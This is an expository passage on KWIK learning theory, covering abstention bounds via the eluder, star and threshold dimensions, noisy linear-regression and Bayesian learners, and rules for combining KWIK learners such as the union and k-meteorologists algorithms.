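Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced a closely related measure, the eluder dimension, in 2013 to analyse bandit algorithms. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, study a version for yes/no functions. (This is Gene Li, not the Lihong Li who helped introduce KWIK.) For a fixed target, their version is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some function in the class agrees with the target on all earlier inputs but disagrees on that one. The same condition defines K(H), so the two numbers are equal.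 Zhang and Chaudhuri's measure for a learner that may make no mistakes also equals K(H).

The 2008 question therefore has an exact answer for yes/no functions with noise-free labels. The answer is partly a restatement, because K(H) describes the adversary's best strategy, and we still have to find the longest sequence for each class. The Littlestone dimension has the same limitation.

Russo and Van Roy's original definition differs from K(H) in two ways. First, it has no fixed target. An input counts if some pair of functions in the class matches on the earlier inputs and differs on the new one, and the pair can change from step to step. Second, it allows a tolerance ε, so two functions match if the square root of the sum of their squared differences on the earlier inputs is at most ε.

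Dropping the fixed target can increase the number but never reduce it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (2013) uses the pair definition without the tolerance. Suppose the inputs are 1 to 20 and the class has two families. Functions in the "low" family give yes on all of 11 to 20 and on at most one of 1 to 10. Functions in the "high" family give yes on all of 1 to 10 and on at most one of 11 to 20. Under the pair definition, all 20 inputs in the sequence 1, 2, …, 20 count, the first ten because of pairs from the low family and the rest because of pairs from the high family.

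The target belongs to only one family, and the learner can soon tell which from the labels. If the target is in the low family, the learner abstains at most twice on the numbers from 11 to 20 before it rules out the whole high family. K(H) for this class is 12, not 20. An upper bound on the original eluder dimension is also an upper bound on K(H), but it may be loose.

The tolerance also raises the number of abstentions. For linear functions of d variables, a noise-free KWIK learner abstains at most d times. With tolerance ε, Li, Foster and colleagues show that the eluder dimension is of the order of d·log(R/ε), where R is the maximum length of the weight vector. The logarithmic factor arises because a competing function now needs to match earlier outputs only approximately, so more functions remain possible.

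Sources disagree about how large the pair definition can be for a finite class when it includes a tolerance. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives a limit of |H| − 1. Li, Foster and colleagues give the number of pairs, |H|(|H| − 1)/2, and report that some classes reach it. A class of three functions shows that |H| − 1 is too low. With a tolerance of 1, let f, g and h have the values 0, 1.2 and 0.6 on the first input, 0, 0.5 and 1.1 on the second, and 0, 0 and 2 on the third. The first input counts because f and g differ by 1.2. The second counts because f and h differ by 1.1, after differing by only 0.6 on the first. The third counts because g and h differ by 2, after two differences of 0.6 that combine to about 0.85. The total is three, but |H| − 1 is two. The limit of |H| − 1 does hold when functions must match exactly, because if f equals g and g equals h, then f equals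 h, which may not be true when they are only approximately equal.

The number of abstentions can depend as much on the possible inputs as on the functions. Suppose a linear function has 1,000 weights, of which at most five aren't zero. According to the 2013 paper on deterministic systems, the eluder dimension is at most ten, twice the maximum number of non-zero weights, if any ten possible inputs remain linearly independent when restricted to any ten of the 1,000 entries. The difference between two such functions has at most ten non-zero weights, so if it is zero on ten of these inputs, it must be zero everywhere. But if the adversary may use inputs with a single non-zero entry, the learner learns only one weight from each label, and it abstains 1,000 times when all the weights are zero.

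### When K(H) is finite

Li, Foster and colleagues also connect K(H) to two simpler quantities. The first is the star number, which Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang introduced to measure how many labels an active learner needs. It is the size of the largest set of points for which some target has, for each point, a rival that agrees with it everywhere in the set except at that point. In the sequence that defines K(H), each rival must match the target only on earlier inputs, but in a star it must match on all the other points. An adversary can therefore force one abstention per point by presenting the points in any order.

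The machine with 20 switches has a large star number. There are 184,756 settings with exactly ten switches on. For each one, the rule that requires exactly those ten switches predicts a start on that setting and on none of the other settings in this group. If the machine actually requires all 20 switches, the learner abstains on every one of these settings, whatever order they come in. The gap between abstentions and mistakes for conjunctions therefore doesn't depend on the adversary choosing a particular order.

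The threshold dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs, each paired with a rival, in which every rival agrees with the target on all earlier inputs and disagrees with it on its own input and all later ones. Thresholds form such a sequence when the target answers no everywhere, because the threshold at 5 disagrees with the target on 5 and every larger number. Thresholds on N points have threshold dimension N and star number 2. Single-point functions have threshold dimension at most 2 and star number N − 1.

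K(H) is at least as large as either quantity, since both kinds of sequence satisfy its condition. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that K(H) is at most 4ᵐ, where m is the larger of the two quantities. Their proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of unavoidable patterns in large structures. For example, any six people include either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers.

In the proof, the people are the steps in the longest sequence of abstentions. The definition of K(H) fixes how each step's rival behaves on earlier inputs but not on later ones, so for any two steps, the earlier step's rival may either match the target on the later step's input or contradict it. A group of steps forms a star if every pair matches and a threshold sequence if every pair contradicts. A long enough sequence must contain a large group of one kind or the other, so K(H) can't be large while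 both quantities stay small.

An exponential gap between m and 4ᵐ is unavoidable. Li, Foster and colleagues use randomly constructed functions to show that for every N there is a class with K(H) equal to N whose star number and threshold dimension are both at most of order log N. The two quantities therefore determine whether K(H) is finite but may be a poor guide to its size.

Earlier results in mathematical logic show that the threshold dimension is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is. It follows that a learner can avoid all errors with a bounded number of abstentions if and only if the class has both a finite mistake bound and a finite star number. Single-point functions on an infinite set have a finite mistake bound but an infinite star number, so they don't meet this condition. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same equivalence for classes of policies (rules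 that choose an agent's actions) with two actions. The equivalence doesn't extend directly to real-valued functions with a tolerance. Li, Foster and colleagues construct a class whose eluder dimension is N, although its star number is 2 and its threshold dimension, in the natural generalization, is 1.

For linear classifiers, or halfspaces, all three numbers are infinite. In the plane, an adversary can place any number of points on a circle, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If the true answer is no for every point, the learner has to abstain on all of them. The learner can efficiently check whether the halfspaces consistent with past answers agree on a new point, but that doesn't limit how often they disagree.

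*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) finds an exact dimension for a related problem, in which the truth may permit several labels for the same input and the learner may answer with a set of labels. The learner errs if its set omits the label that occurs or includes one that the truth rules out. When there are two possible labels, answering with both is similar to abstaining, but it is an error only if the truth permits just one. Kosoy's dimension can reach |H| − 1, as K(H) can, whereas the Littlestone dimension never exceeds log₂|H|. The number of errors over T rounds either stays bounded, grows roughly as √T or grows in proportion to T. KWIK learning has no middle case, because if K(H) is infinite, then for every T the adversary can choose T inputs on which the learner abstains every time.

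### Neural networks

A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Li, Foster and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension of even a single unit grows exponentially with its number of inputs. Kefan Dong, Jiaqi Yang and Tengyu Ma proved the same independently.

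The proof makes the unit act as a single-point function. For any direction, some choice of weights and bias makes the unit output zero except on inputs that point almost exactly in that direction. A high-dimensional space contains many directions with no two close together. The adversary lets the true unit output zero everywhere and presents these directions one at a time. However many zeros the learner has seen, the data are still consistent with a unit that responds only to the next direction.

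If a unit has d inputs, weights and bias of combined length at most R, and a response of height ε in its special direction, there are at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) usable directions. For R = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 9,765,625 directions with 20 inputs and about 9 × 10³⁴ with 100. A learner whose answers must be accurate to within 0.04 has to abstain on every one, because no answer is that close to both 0 and 0.1. The same lower bound applies to any larger network that can reproduce the behaviour of such a unit.

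The difficulty comes from the flat part of the ReLU function, where changing the weights may not change the output. If the unit's response always rises at some minimum rate, Russo and Van Roy's results give an upper bound proportional to d times a logarithmic factor times the square of the ratio between the steepest and shallowest slopes. For a unit with slope 1 above zero and 0.1 below it, the squared ratio is 100, so the bound is larger than for a linear function but not exponential in d.

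Other measures don't remove the problem. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) defines a dimension that is never larger than the eluder dimension, but the same packing of directions gives a lower bound on it for ReLU functions. These results rule out a practical KWIK bound for a class that includes all ReLU units with many inputs, unless the theory restricts the weights or the inputs. They assume that the adversary may choose any input and that the weights may take any value within the limit on their length, so they don't show that a trained network would meet such inputs in ordinary use.

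## Noisy answers: measuring when an estimate can be trusted

The counts so far apply when the label after each abstention is correct and the same question always has the same answer. But a worn machine may start on only nine attempts out of ten with the same switches on, so the useful prediction is the probability that it starts. In the noisy version of the KWIK protocol, the learner must predict this probability to within ε, but after an abstention it sees only a 1 if the machine starts or a 0 if it doesn't. A single 1 rules out only a probability of exactly zero, so the learner has to abstain on the same question many times and average the results.

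### Coins and dice

The simplest case is one coin with an unknown probability p of landing heads. The learner abstains on the first m flips, computes the share of heads, p̂, and answers p̂ from then on. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

The learner needs the right-hand side to be at most δ. Solving for m gives the number of abstentions:

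m ≥ (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

For δ = 0.05, this is 185 abstentions at ε = 0.1 and 18,445 at ε = 0.01. Ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many abstentions because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Greater confidence requires far fewer extra abstentions. At ε = 0.1, cutting δ by a factor of 100, to 0.0005, raises the count from 185 to 415.

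The 5% chance of failure covers a run of any length because the learner never changes its estimate p̂ after its last abstention. Its answers are therefore all within ε of p or, if the 185 flips were unrepresentative, all inaccurate.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every coin. For a fair coin, the usual normal approximation gives about 97 flips instead of 185. But the factor 1/ε² is unavoidable, because any method needs on the order of 1/ε² flips to distinguish a fair coin from one with p = 0.5 + 2ε.

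A die with n faces needs a probability for each face, and the learner should also be accurate about events that combine faces, such as rolling an even number. A six-sided die has 62 such events, leaving out the impossible one and the certain one. For any one of them, the chance that the observed share exceeds the true probability by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). The chance that this happens for at least one event is at most 62 times as large. Underestimates need no separate treatment, because underestimating "even" means overestimating "odd". For n faces, the learner needs

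m ≥ (1/(2ε²)) ln((2ⁿ − 2)/δ).

With two faces, this formula is the same as the coin formula. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 357 rolls for six faces and 843 for twenty, so the number of rolls grows roughly in proportion to the number of faces. Balsubramani reports a slightly larger bound, of order (n/ε²) ln(n/δ).

### Noisy linear regression

Unlike a coin learner, which sees the same input every time, a learner with many inputs may never see one twice, so it has to combine observations of different inputs. The navigating agent did this when it worked out the cost of an edge marked [0, 1, 1] by subtracting the cost of [1, 0, 0] from the cost of [1, 1, 1]. If traffic adds a random amount to every cost the agent observes, the subtraction still gives the right answer on average, but the result also combines the random amounts from both observations.

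A learner can estimate an output as a weighted sum of earlier observations. If each observation has independent noise of typical size σ, the estimate's typical error is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After one trip on the middle path, the agent has four observations of [1, 1, 1] and one of [1, 0, 0]. It averages the four and subtracts the one, so the weights are ¼ four times and −1 once, and the error is about 1.12σ. After 100 trips, it can average 400 observations of the first edge type and 100 of the second, and the error falls to about 0.11σ. A learner with noisy observations therefore has to check whether the earlier inputs determine the answer and whether it has enough observations to average out the noise.

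Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman devised a KWIK learner that makes both checks. Each input x is a vector of d numbers, and each observation is w\*·x plus noise that averages to zero, where w\* is an unknown weight vector. Both x and w\* have length at most 1. The learner stores the inputs on which it abstained, with their observed outputs. For a new input x, it proceeds as follows.

1. It measures how much data it has in each direction. For a given direction, it squares the component of every stored input along that direction and adds the squares. It picks d perpendicular directions that suit the data (the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where X is the matrix with one stored input per row) and calls a direction well sampled if its total is at least 1.
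2. It splits x into a part that lies in the well-sampled directions and a remainder, v.
3. It writes the well-sampled part as a weighted sum of stored inputs, using the smallest weights that work. These weights form a vector q.
4. It compares the length of q with a threshold α₁ and the length of v with a threshold α₂. If either is too long, it abstains, observes the noisy output and stores the new pair.
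5. Otherwise, it finds the weight vector ŵ of length at most 1 that best fits the stored data by least squares, and answers ŵ·x.

The length of q measures how well past inputs cover the new one, with a shorter q meaning better coverage. If the learner has stored k copies of a unit-length input and nothing else, q for that input has k entries of 1/k, so its length is 1/√k. The length of v measures how much of the new input lies in directions where the learner has little or no data. In the noise-free case, the learner abstained whenever any part of x lay outside the span of the stored inputs. With noise, it tolerates a small part outside the span, but it also requires repeated observations.

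Two lemmas turn these tests into a KWIK guarantee. One limits the error of an answer:

|ŵ·x − w\*·x| ≤ ‖q‖·G + 2‖v‖.

G is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the fitted and true outputs on the stored inputs. The well-sampled part of x is a weighted sum of stored inputs, so the error on it is the same weighted sum of the errors on those inputs, which can't exceed ‖q‖·G. The data give almost no information about the remainder, but ŵ and w\* both have length at most 1, so they differ by at most 2. The learner restricts the length of the fitted vector to guarantee this bound. With α₂ = ε/4 and α₁ = ε/(2G), each term is at most ε/2.

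The other lemma limits the number of abstentions. Each abstention adds data in a direction where the learner had too little. Since k copies of an input reduce ‖q‖ to 1/√k, one direction can cause only about 1/α₁² abstentions, and d directions about d/α₁². The lemma extends this to inputs that mix directions, with an extra logarithmic factor. The test on v adds about d/ε² abstentions, which is a smaller number.

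The bound then depends on G, and a cautious estimate of G makes it much larger. Suppose the analysis can guarantee only that G is at most about (dm)^(1/4) after m abstentions. Choosing α₁ of the order of ε²/d gives m ≈ d³/ε⁴. The estimate of G is then d/ε, and ‖q‖·G is at most about ε, as required. This matches the learner's KWIK bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. For 20 dimensions and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is 8 × 10⁷.

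### One threshold instead of two

*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) simplifies the learner by adding d invented observations to the data, each pairing a unit input along a different coordinate with an output of zero. The least squares problem then has a unique solution even before any real data arrive, but the invented outputs pull every prediction towards zero. If the pull on the prediction for a new input is strong, the real data don't determine that prediction well enough, and the learner abstains.

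The learner needs only the matrix Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹, where the identity matrix I represents the invented observations. It abstains when ‖Qx‖ exceeds a single threshold α. It can update Q after each abstention in about d² arithmetic operations, whereas the earlier learner's computation per round grows with the length of the run.

The learner abstains at most 2d/α² times, whatever inputs the adversary chooses. This follows from the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries, which starts at d and always stays positive. Each abstention lowers the trace by at least ‖Qx‖²/2, which is more than α²/2. With α of the order of ε², the bound is about d/ε⁴, or 200,000 in the 20-dimensional example.

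The part of the proof that covers accuracy is less secure. It treats the error on a new input as a weighted sum of the noise in earlier observations and applies Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for observations that arrive in sequence. Azuma's inequality requires each weight to be fixed before the noise it multiplies is drawn. But the weights depend on Q, which includes later inputs, and an adaptive adversary can choose those inputs after seeing the effects of the earlier noise. The step is sound if all the inputs are fixed in advance. The 2011 article by Li and colleagues, which reviews the same algorithm, describes its bound as comparable to d³/ε⁴ and does not credit the improvement.

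Walsh and colleagues also compared the two learners on a simulated stock-trading task, in 20 runs of 250 steps. Each had to learn which holdings paid off, and the newer learner reached a good policy sooner. Both used thresholds of 1.0, far looser than the theorem requires, so the result supports the method as a practical heuristic more than it tests the guarantee.

### What an adaptive adversary adds

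An adaptive adversary has no advantage over an oblivious one when labels are noise-free. It does have an advantage when labels are noisy, because neither adversary can predict the noise, but the adaptive adversary learns something about it from the learner's answers.

*Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009) studies nearly the same regression problem with an oblivious adversary. The learner predicts a label of +1 or −1 whose expected value is a linear function of the input, and it can ask to see the true label. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of the expected value is within ε on every round where it doesn't ask. It asks for Õ(d/ε²) labels, or 2,000 in the example before constants and logarithms.

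Their learner decides whether to ask using only the inputs, not the labels. If the adversary has fixed the inputs beforehand, the rounds on which the learner asks are therefore fixed too. The error on any given input is then a weighted sum of independent noise terms whose weights don't depend on the noise, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The learner tests a quantity close to x·Qx, which directly measures the variance of the estimate. Walsh and colleagues use the looser ‖Qx‖, which must fall to about ε² to guarantee the same accuracy. Their proof limits the sum of the squares of ‖Qx‖, which puts a factor of 1/ε⁴ in their bound.

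An adversary that chooses inputs adaptively can cause larger errors. The estimated weight vector has a random error in each of the d directions, and for an input chosen beforehand, these errors partly cancel. But an adversary that knows the true weights and sees the learner's predictions can work out the direction of the estimate's error and present an input that points exactly that way, so that all the errors add up. The squared error on this input is about d times larger, so the learner needs about d times as much data to keep it below ε².

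In *Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers*, Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2010) bound the number of questions a learner asks against an adaptive adversary. The learner computes a margin of error for each estimate, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true value is within that margin of the estimate on every round. The learner needs to get only the sign right, so it asks when zero is also within the margin. Over T rounds, it asks at most on the order of d² log²(T/δ)/ε² questions, plus the number of rounds on which the expected label is within ε of zero.

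Those extra rounds show how predicting a label differs from predicting its probability. If an input's label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no amount of data settles which is more likely, so Dekel and colleagues' learner keeps asking indefinitely if an adversary presents that input on every round. A KWIK learner predicts the probability, so it can eventually answer "about one half". It can also use the margin of error, by abstaining whenever the margin exceeds ε. The proof limits the sum of the squared margins over the rounds with questions to about d² log²(T/δ), so such a learner abstains at most about d² log²(T/δ)/ε² times, without the extra term.

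| Learner | Adversary | Leading term | d = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strehl and Littman | Adaptive | d³/ε⁴ | 80,000,000 |
| Walsh and colleagues | Adaptive claimed; proof sound for oblivious | d/ε⁴ | 200,000 |
| Abstaining on the margin of Dekel and colleagues | Adaptive | d²/ε² | 40,000 |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Oblivious | d/ε² | 2,000 |

The leading terms are useful for comparing growth rates but predict actual counts poorly. With the constants and logarithms included, the bound in the third row is about 60 million for a run of a million rounds with δ = 0.05, so it doesn't limit the count in that run.

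The last two bounds also grow with the length of the run. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give round t a failure allowance of δ/(t(t + 1)), which adds up to at most δ over all rounds, and the shrinking allowance forces the learner to keep asking now and then. The growth is slow. For δ = 0.05, ln(T/δ) rises from about 10 for a thousand rounds to about 17 for a million. Still, a KWIK bound must hold for a run of any length, so the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues isn't strictly a KWIK bound. The dependence on T looks removable for the margin of Dekel and colleagues, because the estimate changes only when a label arrives and the proof could divide δ among labels instead of rounds.

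Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that any learner needs at least on the order of d/ε² labels, even when the inputs are fixed in advance, so their upper bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Against an adaptive adversary, a factor of d still separates the known upper bound from this lower bound.

In a test on 10,000 random points in the plane, their learner's largest error stayed below ε at every setting, as the theorem predicts. The error was so far below ε that they call the algorithm "dramatically underconfident", and changing ε barely affected the error. For their remaining experiments they used a looser rule, with ε set to 1 and no dependence on the length of the run.

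### From a noise-free learner to a noisy one

With noisy answers, a KWIK learner can still answer when the remaining hypotheses agree, but it needs a different rule for eliminating hypotheses, because a single contradictory observation no longer proves one wrong. It can't rely on repeating each question until the average settles, because it doesn't choose its questions and the same input may never return.

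Take the eight thresholds on the numbers 1 to 7, and suppose each label is wrong with a known probability of 0.1. Each threshold now gives each number a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of being labelled yes. The learner finds the threshold that best fits the labels by least squares. It then sums the squared differences between each threshold's predictions and the best one's over the labelled inputs, and keeps the thresholds whose sum is at most β. With β = 2 ln(|H|/δ), the learner keeps the true threshold throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. For |H| = 8 and δ = 0.05, β is about 10.2.

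Two survivors can each have a total squared difference of up to β from the best fit, so their total squared difference from each other can be up to 4β, or about 40.6. Each labelled input on which they disagree adds 0.8² = 0.64, so they can have disagreed on at most 63. Once the learner has seen 64 labels for the number 5, no two survivors disagree about 5, so it answers. It therefore abstains at most 64 times per number, or 448 times in all, compared with seven when labels are always right.

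Russo and Van Roy's analysis of bandit algorithms contains the general version of this argument. The number of abstentions is at most 4β/ε² + 1 times the eluder dimension, as they originally defined it, with tolerance ε. The eluder dimension plays the role of the seven numbers in the example, and the multiplier accounts for noise. For linear functions, both the eluder dimension and β are of order d, up to logarithms, so the bound is again of order d²/ε², up to logarithms. The argument also holds against an adaptive adversary. It doesn't help with a class whose eluder dimension is exponential, such as the ReLU units, and it can be hard to compute which hypotheses remain.

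### Bayesian and Gaussian-process learners

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, so it never has to decide when to discard a hypothesis. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag turn such a learner into a KWIK learner in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2018, first published in 2013). It has K models of a process that emits symbols one at a time, and each model assigns probabilities to the next symbol given all the previous ones. The learner starts with equal weights on the models and predicts with their weighted average, the mixture.

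The learner considers a model plausible if the probability the model assigned to the observed sequence has never fallen below δ times the probability the mixture assigned. It abstains if any plausible model's next prediction is more than ε away from the mixture's.

Suppose one model describes a fair coin, the other a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and δ is 0.05. After six heads in a row, the fair model's probability for the sequence is 5.7% of the mixture's, so the learner still considers that model plausible. After seven heads the ratio is 3.2%, and the learner rules the model out. If the coin is fair, the chance that the ratio ever falls below 5%, even in an infinite run, is at most 5%, so a single δ covers every round.

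The Bayesian learner abstains at most on the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) times, where ε is the largest permitted error in the probability of any event. This matches the bound for the k-meteorologists algorithm, an earlier method that compares a finite set of models in pairs. The Bayesian learner takes time proportional to K on each round, while a simple implementation of the earlier method takes time proportional to K². However, the Bayesian learner sees the next symbol on every round, even when it has made a prediction, which is more feedback than a KWIK learner normally gets.

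Lattimore and colleagues find a gap between total error and abstentions, like the one between mistakes and abstentions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture's total error over an infinite run is at most ln K + 2 ln(1/δ), measured by squared Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, that is about 13. The mixture is therefore accurate on nearly every round, but the learner can't tell which rounds those are, and the number of abstentions grows with K instead of ln K. The worst case arises when only one model at a time differs from the mixture, much as an adversary can present the rivals of a single-point function one by one.

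Gaussian processes extend regression to smooth functions of unknown shape. For each input, a Gaussian process gives a predicted value and a variance, which is small near inputs with known outputs and large far from them. The variance serves the same purpose as x·Qx in linear regression. The method of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also works in this setting, with d replaced by a quantity that depends on how spread out the data are. In 2014, Robert Grande, Thomas Walsh and Jonathan How proved KWIK guarantees for a Gaussian-process learner that answers only where the variance is low.

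When the target function is smooth, a label also gives information about nearby inputs, so the number of abstentions depends on how many neighbourhoods it takes to cover the input space. If a label is informative only within a cell one tenth as wide as the space in each direction, there are ten cells in one dimension and a million in six. An adversary can choose inputs from every cell, but an agent whose inputs stay in one small region needs labels only there.

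## Building larger learners from smaller ones

Each learner so far handles a single kind of function, such as one coin or one linear function. Many problems mix several kinds, and Li and colleagues give rules for combining existing KWIK learners instead of designing a new one for each mixture. The combined learner runs the smaller ones, its components, side by side. Whenever it abstains, either a component has abstained, or two components disagree and the label helps identify which is wrong. Each of these can happen only a limited number of times, so the combined learner also has a finite bound on its abstentions. It is therefore a KWIK learner itself and can be a component of a larger one.

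### Separate inputs

Suppose there are ten coins, each with its own probability of heads. In each round the adversary names a coin, and the learner must predict that coin's probability. The input-partition rule gives each coin its own coin learner and passes each question to the one responsible. In general, if the inputs divide into k separate parts and component i can learn part i with at most Bᵢ(ε, δ) abstentions, the combined learner's bound is

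B(ε, δ) = Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k).

The accuracy ε stays the same because exactly one component answers each question. Each component needs a smaller failure probability, though, because the combined learner fails if any component does. If each of the ten coin learners had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail in about 40% of runs. Allowing each only 0.5% keeps the combined failure probability at or below 5%, since the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. At ε = 0.1, this raises the number of abstentions per coin from 185 to 300, or 3,000 for all ten.

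Memorization is a special case of this rule in which each input has its own component, and each component abstains once. The rule works only if the learner knows beforehand which component each input belongs to.

### Several outputs at once

If each question instead asks about all the coins together, the learner must return ten probabilities. The cross-product rule abstains if any component abstains and otherwise returns all the components' answers. The bound is again Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k), because each abstention by the combined learner counts toward the bound of at least one component.

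The sum of the components' bounds is the worst case. Ten coin learners that start together all abstain on the same 300 rounds, so the combined learner abstains 300 times, not 3,000. An adversary can reach the full sum if the components have separate inputs. For example, with ten noise-free linear learners that have three weights each, it can send an unfamiliar vector to one learner and zeros to the other nine, which can answer zero without any data. Doing this three times for each learner forces 30 abstentions.

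The 2011 article also gives an output-combination rule that applies when a known function merges the outputs of k components. The bound on "I don't know" answers is Σ Bᵢ(αε, δ/k), where α is small enough that the merged output is within ε whenever every component is within αε. For example, a learner can predict the expected number of heads from ten coins by adding its estimates of each coin's probability of heads. The estimates could all be too high or all too low, so α is 1/10.

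Noise greatly increases the number of abstentions. To estimate the expected total to within 0.1, the rule requires each coin's estimate to be accurate to within 0.01, and each coin learner then abstains 29,958 times. If the ten coins are independent and flipped together, their errors partly cancel, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the total shows that 1,845 rounds are enough. The rule can't use this cancellation because it relies only on each component's guarantee.

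After the combined learner says "I don't know", the cross-product and output-combination rules both need an observation for each component. For example, a learner that saw only the total number of heads from ten coins couldn't train a separate learner for each coin.

### One of several classes

The union rule handles uncertainty about the hypothesis class. Its components all receive the same input and predict the same output, but each assumes a different class, and only one of these classes needs to contain the target. With noise-free labels, the rule works as follows.

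1. Ask every surviving component for a prediction.
2. If none abstains and they all agree, return their answer.
3. Otherwise, abstain and observe the true output.
4. Pass that output to the components that abstained, and delete any component that predicted something else.

A component survives step 4 if it abstained or was right. (The 2011 article appears to print this condition with its inequality reversed, which would keep the components that were wrong. The 2008 paper states the condition correctly but has a sign error in the bound, with 1 − k where k − 1 belongs.)

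Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with two classes of functions on the real line, each with a KWIK bound of 2. One contains the functions that give the distance from x to an unknown point c, and the other contains the straight lines mx + b.

| Input | Distance learner | Line learner | Combined learner | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 2 |
| 8 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5/3 | ⊥ | 3 |

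The first output leaves two possible positions for c, 0 and 4, and the second leaves only 4. The same two outputs determine the line, x/3 + 4/3. On the input 1, the distance learner predicts |1 − 4| = 3 and the line learner predicts 1/3 + 4/3 = 5/3. The predictions differ, so at least one is wrong. The combined learner abstains, observes 3 and deletes the line learner. From then on it gives the distance learner's answers.

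The general bound is

B(ε, δ) = (k − 1) + Σ Bᵢ(ε/2, δ/k).

The sum covers the rounds on which a component abstains. On any other abstention, the components disagree, so the learner uses the label to delete at least one of them. This can happen at most k − 1 times because the learner never deletes the component with the right class. In the example, the bound is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but the learner abstained only three times because both components learned from each of the first two labels. No sequence of inputs can cause more than three abstentions in this example, since two different inputs always leave each class with at most one candidate.

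The accuracy ε/2 matters when the components' answers are only approximate. If all the predictions lie within ε of each other, the combined learner answers with the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. The right component's prediction is within ε/2 of the truth, and the midpoint is within ε/2 of that prediction, so the answer is within ε of the truth. If two predictions are more than ε apart, they can't both be within ε/2 of the truth, and the label shows which component to delete.

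Enumeration is the union rule with one function in each class. The components then never abstain, and the bound becomes |H| − 1.

### When labels are noisy

The union rule deletes a component after one wrong prediction, which is unsafe when the labels are random. If one component predicts a 70% chance of rain and another predicts 40%, both rain and a dry day are possible under either forecast, so one day's weather cannot rule out either component.

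The noisy union rule therefore compares the forecasters' records over all the inputs on which they disagreed. It scores each forecast by its squared error, (q − z)², where q is the forecast probability of rain and z is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of rain is 70%, the errors are as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Squared error of 0.7 | Squared error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
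| Rain | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Dry | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The worse forecaster has the smaller squared error on every dry day, but the better one has the smaller average. If the true probability is p, the expected squared error of a forecast q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when q = p. In the table, the difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4. Average absolute error, however, can be smaller for an inaccurate forecaster. With a 70% chance of rain, a forecaster who always says 100% has an average absolute error of 0.30, while the accurate forecaster has 0.42.

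Li and colleagues worked out the case of two components in 2008. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) gives the full algorithm for k components. In the meteorologists problem, a newcomer to a town with k weather forecasters wants to find out which one to trust. "Adaptive" means the forecasters are themselves KWIK learners, which may still be learning.

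1. Run each component with accuracy ε/8 and failure probability δ/(k + 1).
2. If any surviving component abstains, abstain and pass the observation to those that did.
3. If all the predictions lie within ε of each other, return the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
4. Otherwise, abstain and observe the outcome. For every pair of components whose predictions differ by at least ε/2, add the difference between their squared errors to a running total for that pair.
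5. Once a pair has m such comparisons, delete the component with the larger total error.

Here m is of the order of (1/ε²) ln(k/δ), which is enough to make it unlikely that the right component ever loses a comparison. The bound for the whole algorithm is

O((k/ε²) ln(k/δ)) + Σ Bᵢ(ε/8, δ/(k + 1)).

The first term does not grow with k², even though there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, because step 4 uses a threshold of ε/2. When the highest and lowest predictions are more than ε apart, at least one of them differs by ε/2 or more from the right component's prediction. Each abstention in step 4 therefore adds a comparison to a pair that includes the right component, even though the learner doesn't know which component that is. There are only k − 1 such pairs, and each has at most m comparisons before the learner removes the rival, so step 4 causes at most (k − 1)m abstentions.

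The same threshold explains the accuracy of ε/8. Small errors in the right component's predictions reduce its expected advantage over a rival. If its error is at most ε/8 and the gap is at least ε/2, it keeps at least half the advantage it would have had with perfect predictions. With only two components, every comparison involves a gap of more than ε, so an accuracy of ε/4 is enough, which is the figure in the 2008 paper.

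With ten fixed forecasters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an m of about 24,300, so the learner may abstain nearly 219,000 times. This m is large enough for the smallest gaps that count, but the algorithm requires m comparisons even when the gaps are large. The inequality that Li and colleagues use depends on the sum of the squared gaps, so the learner could safely stop comparing two forecasters when that sum reaches about 61. If the two always differed by 0.5, this would take about 240 disagreements.

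### Whether the cost can be lower

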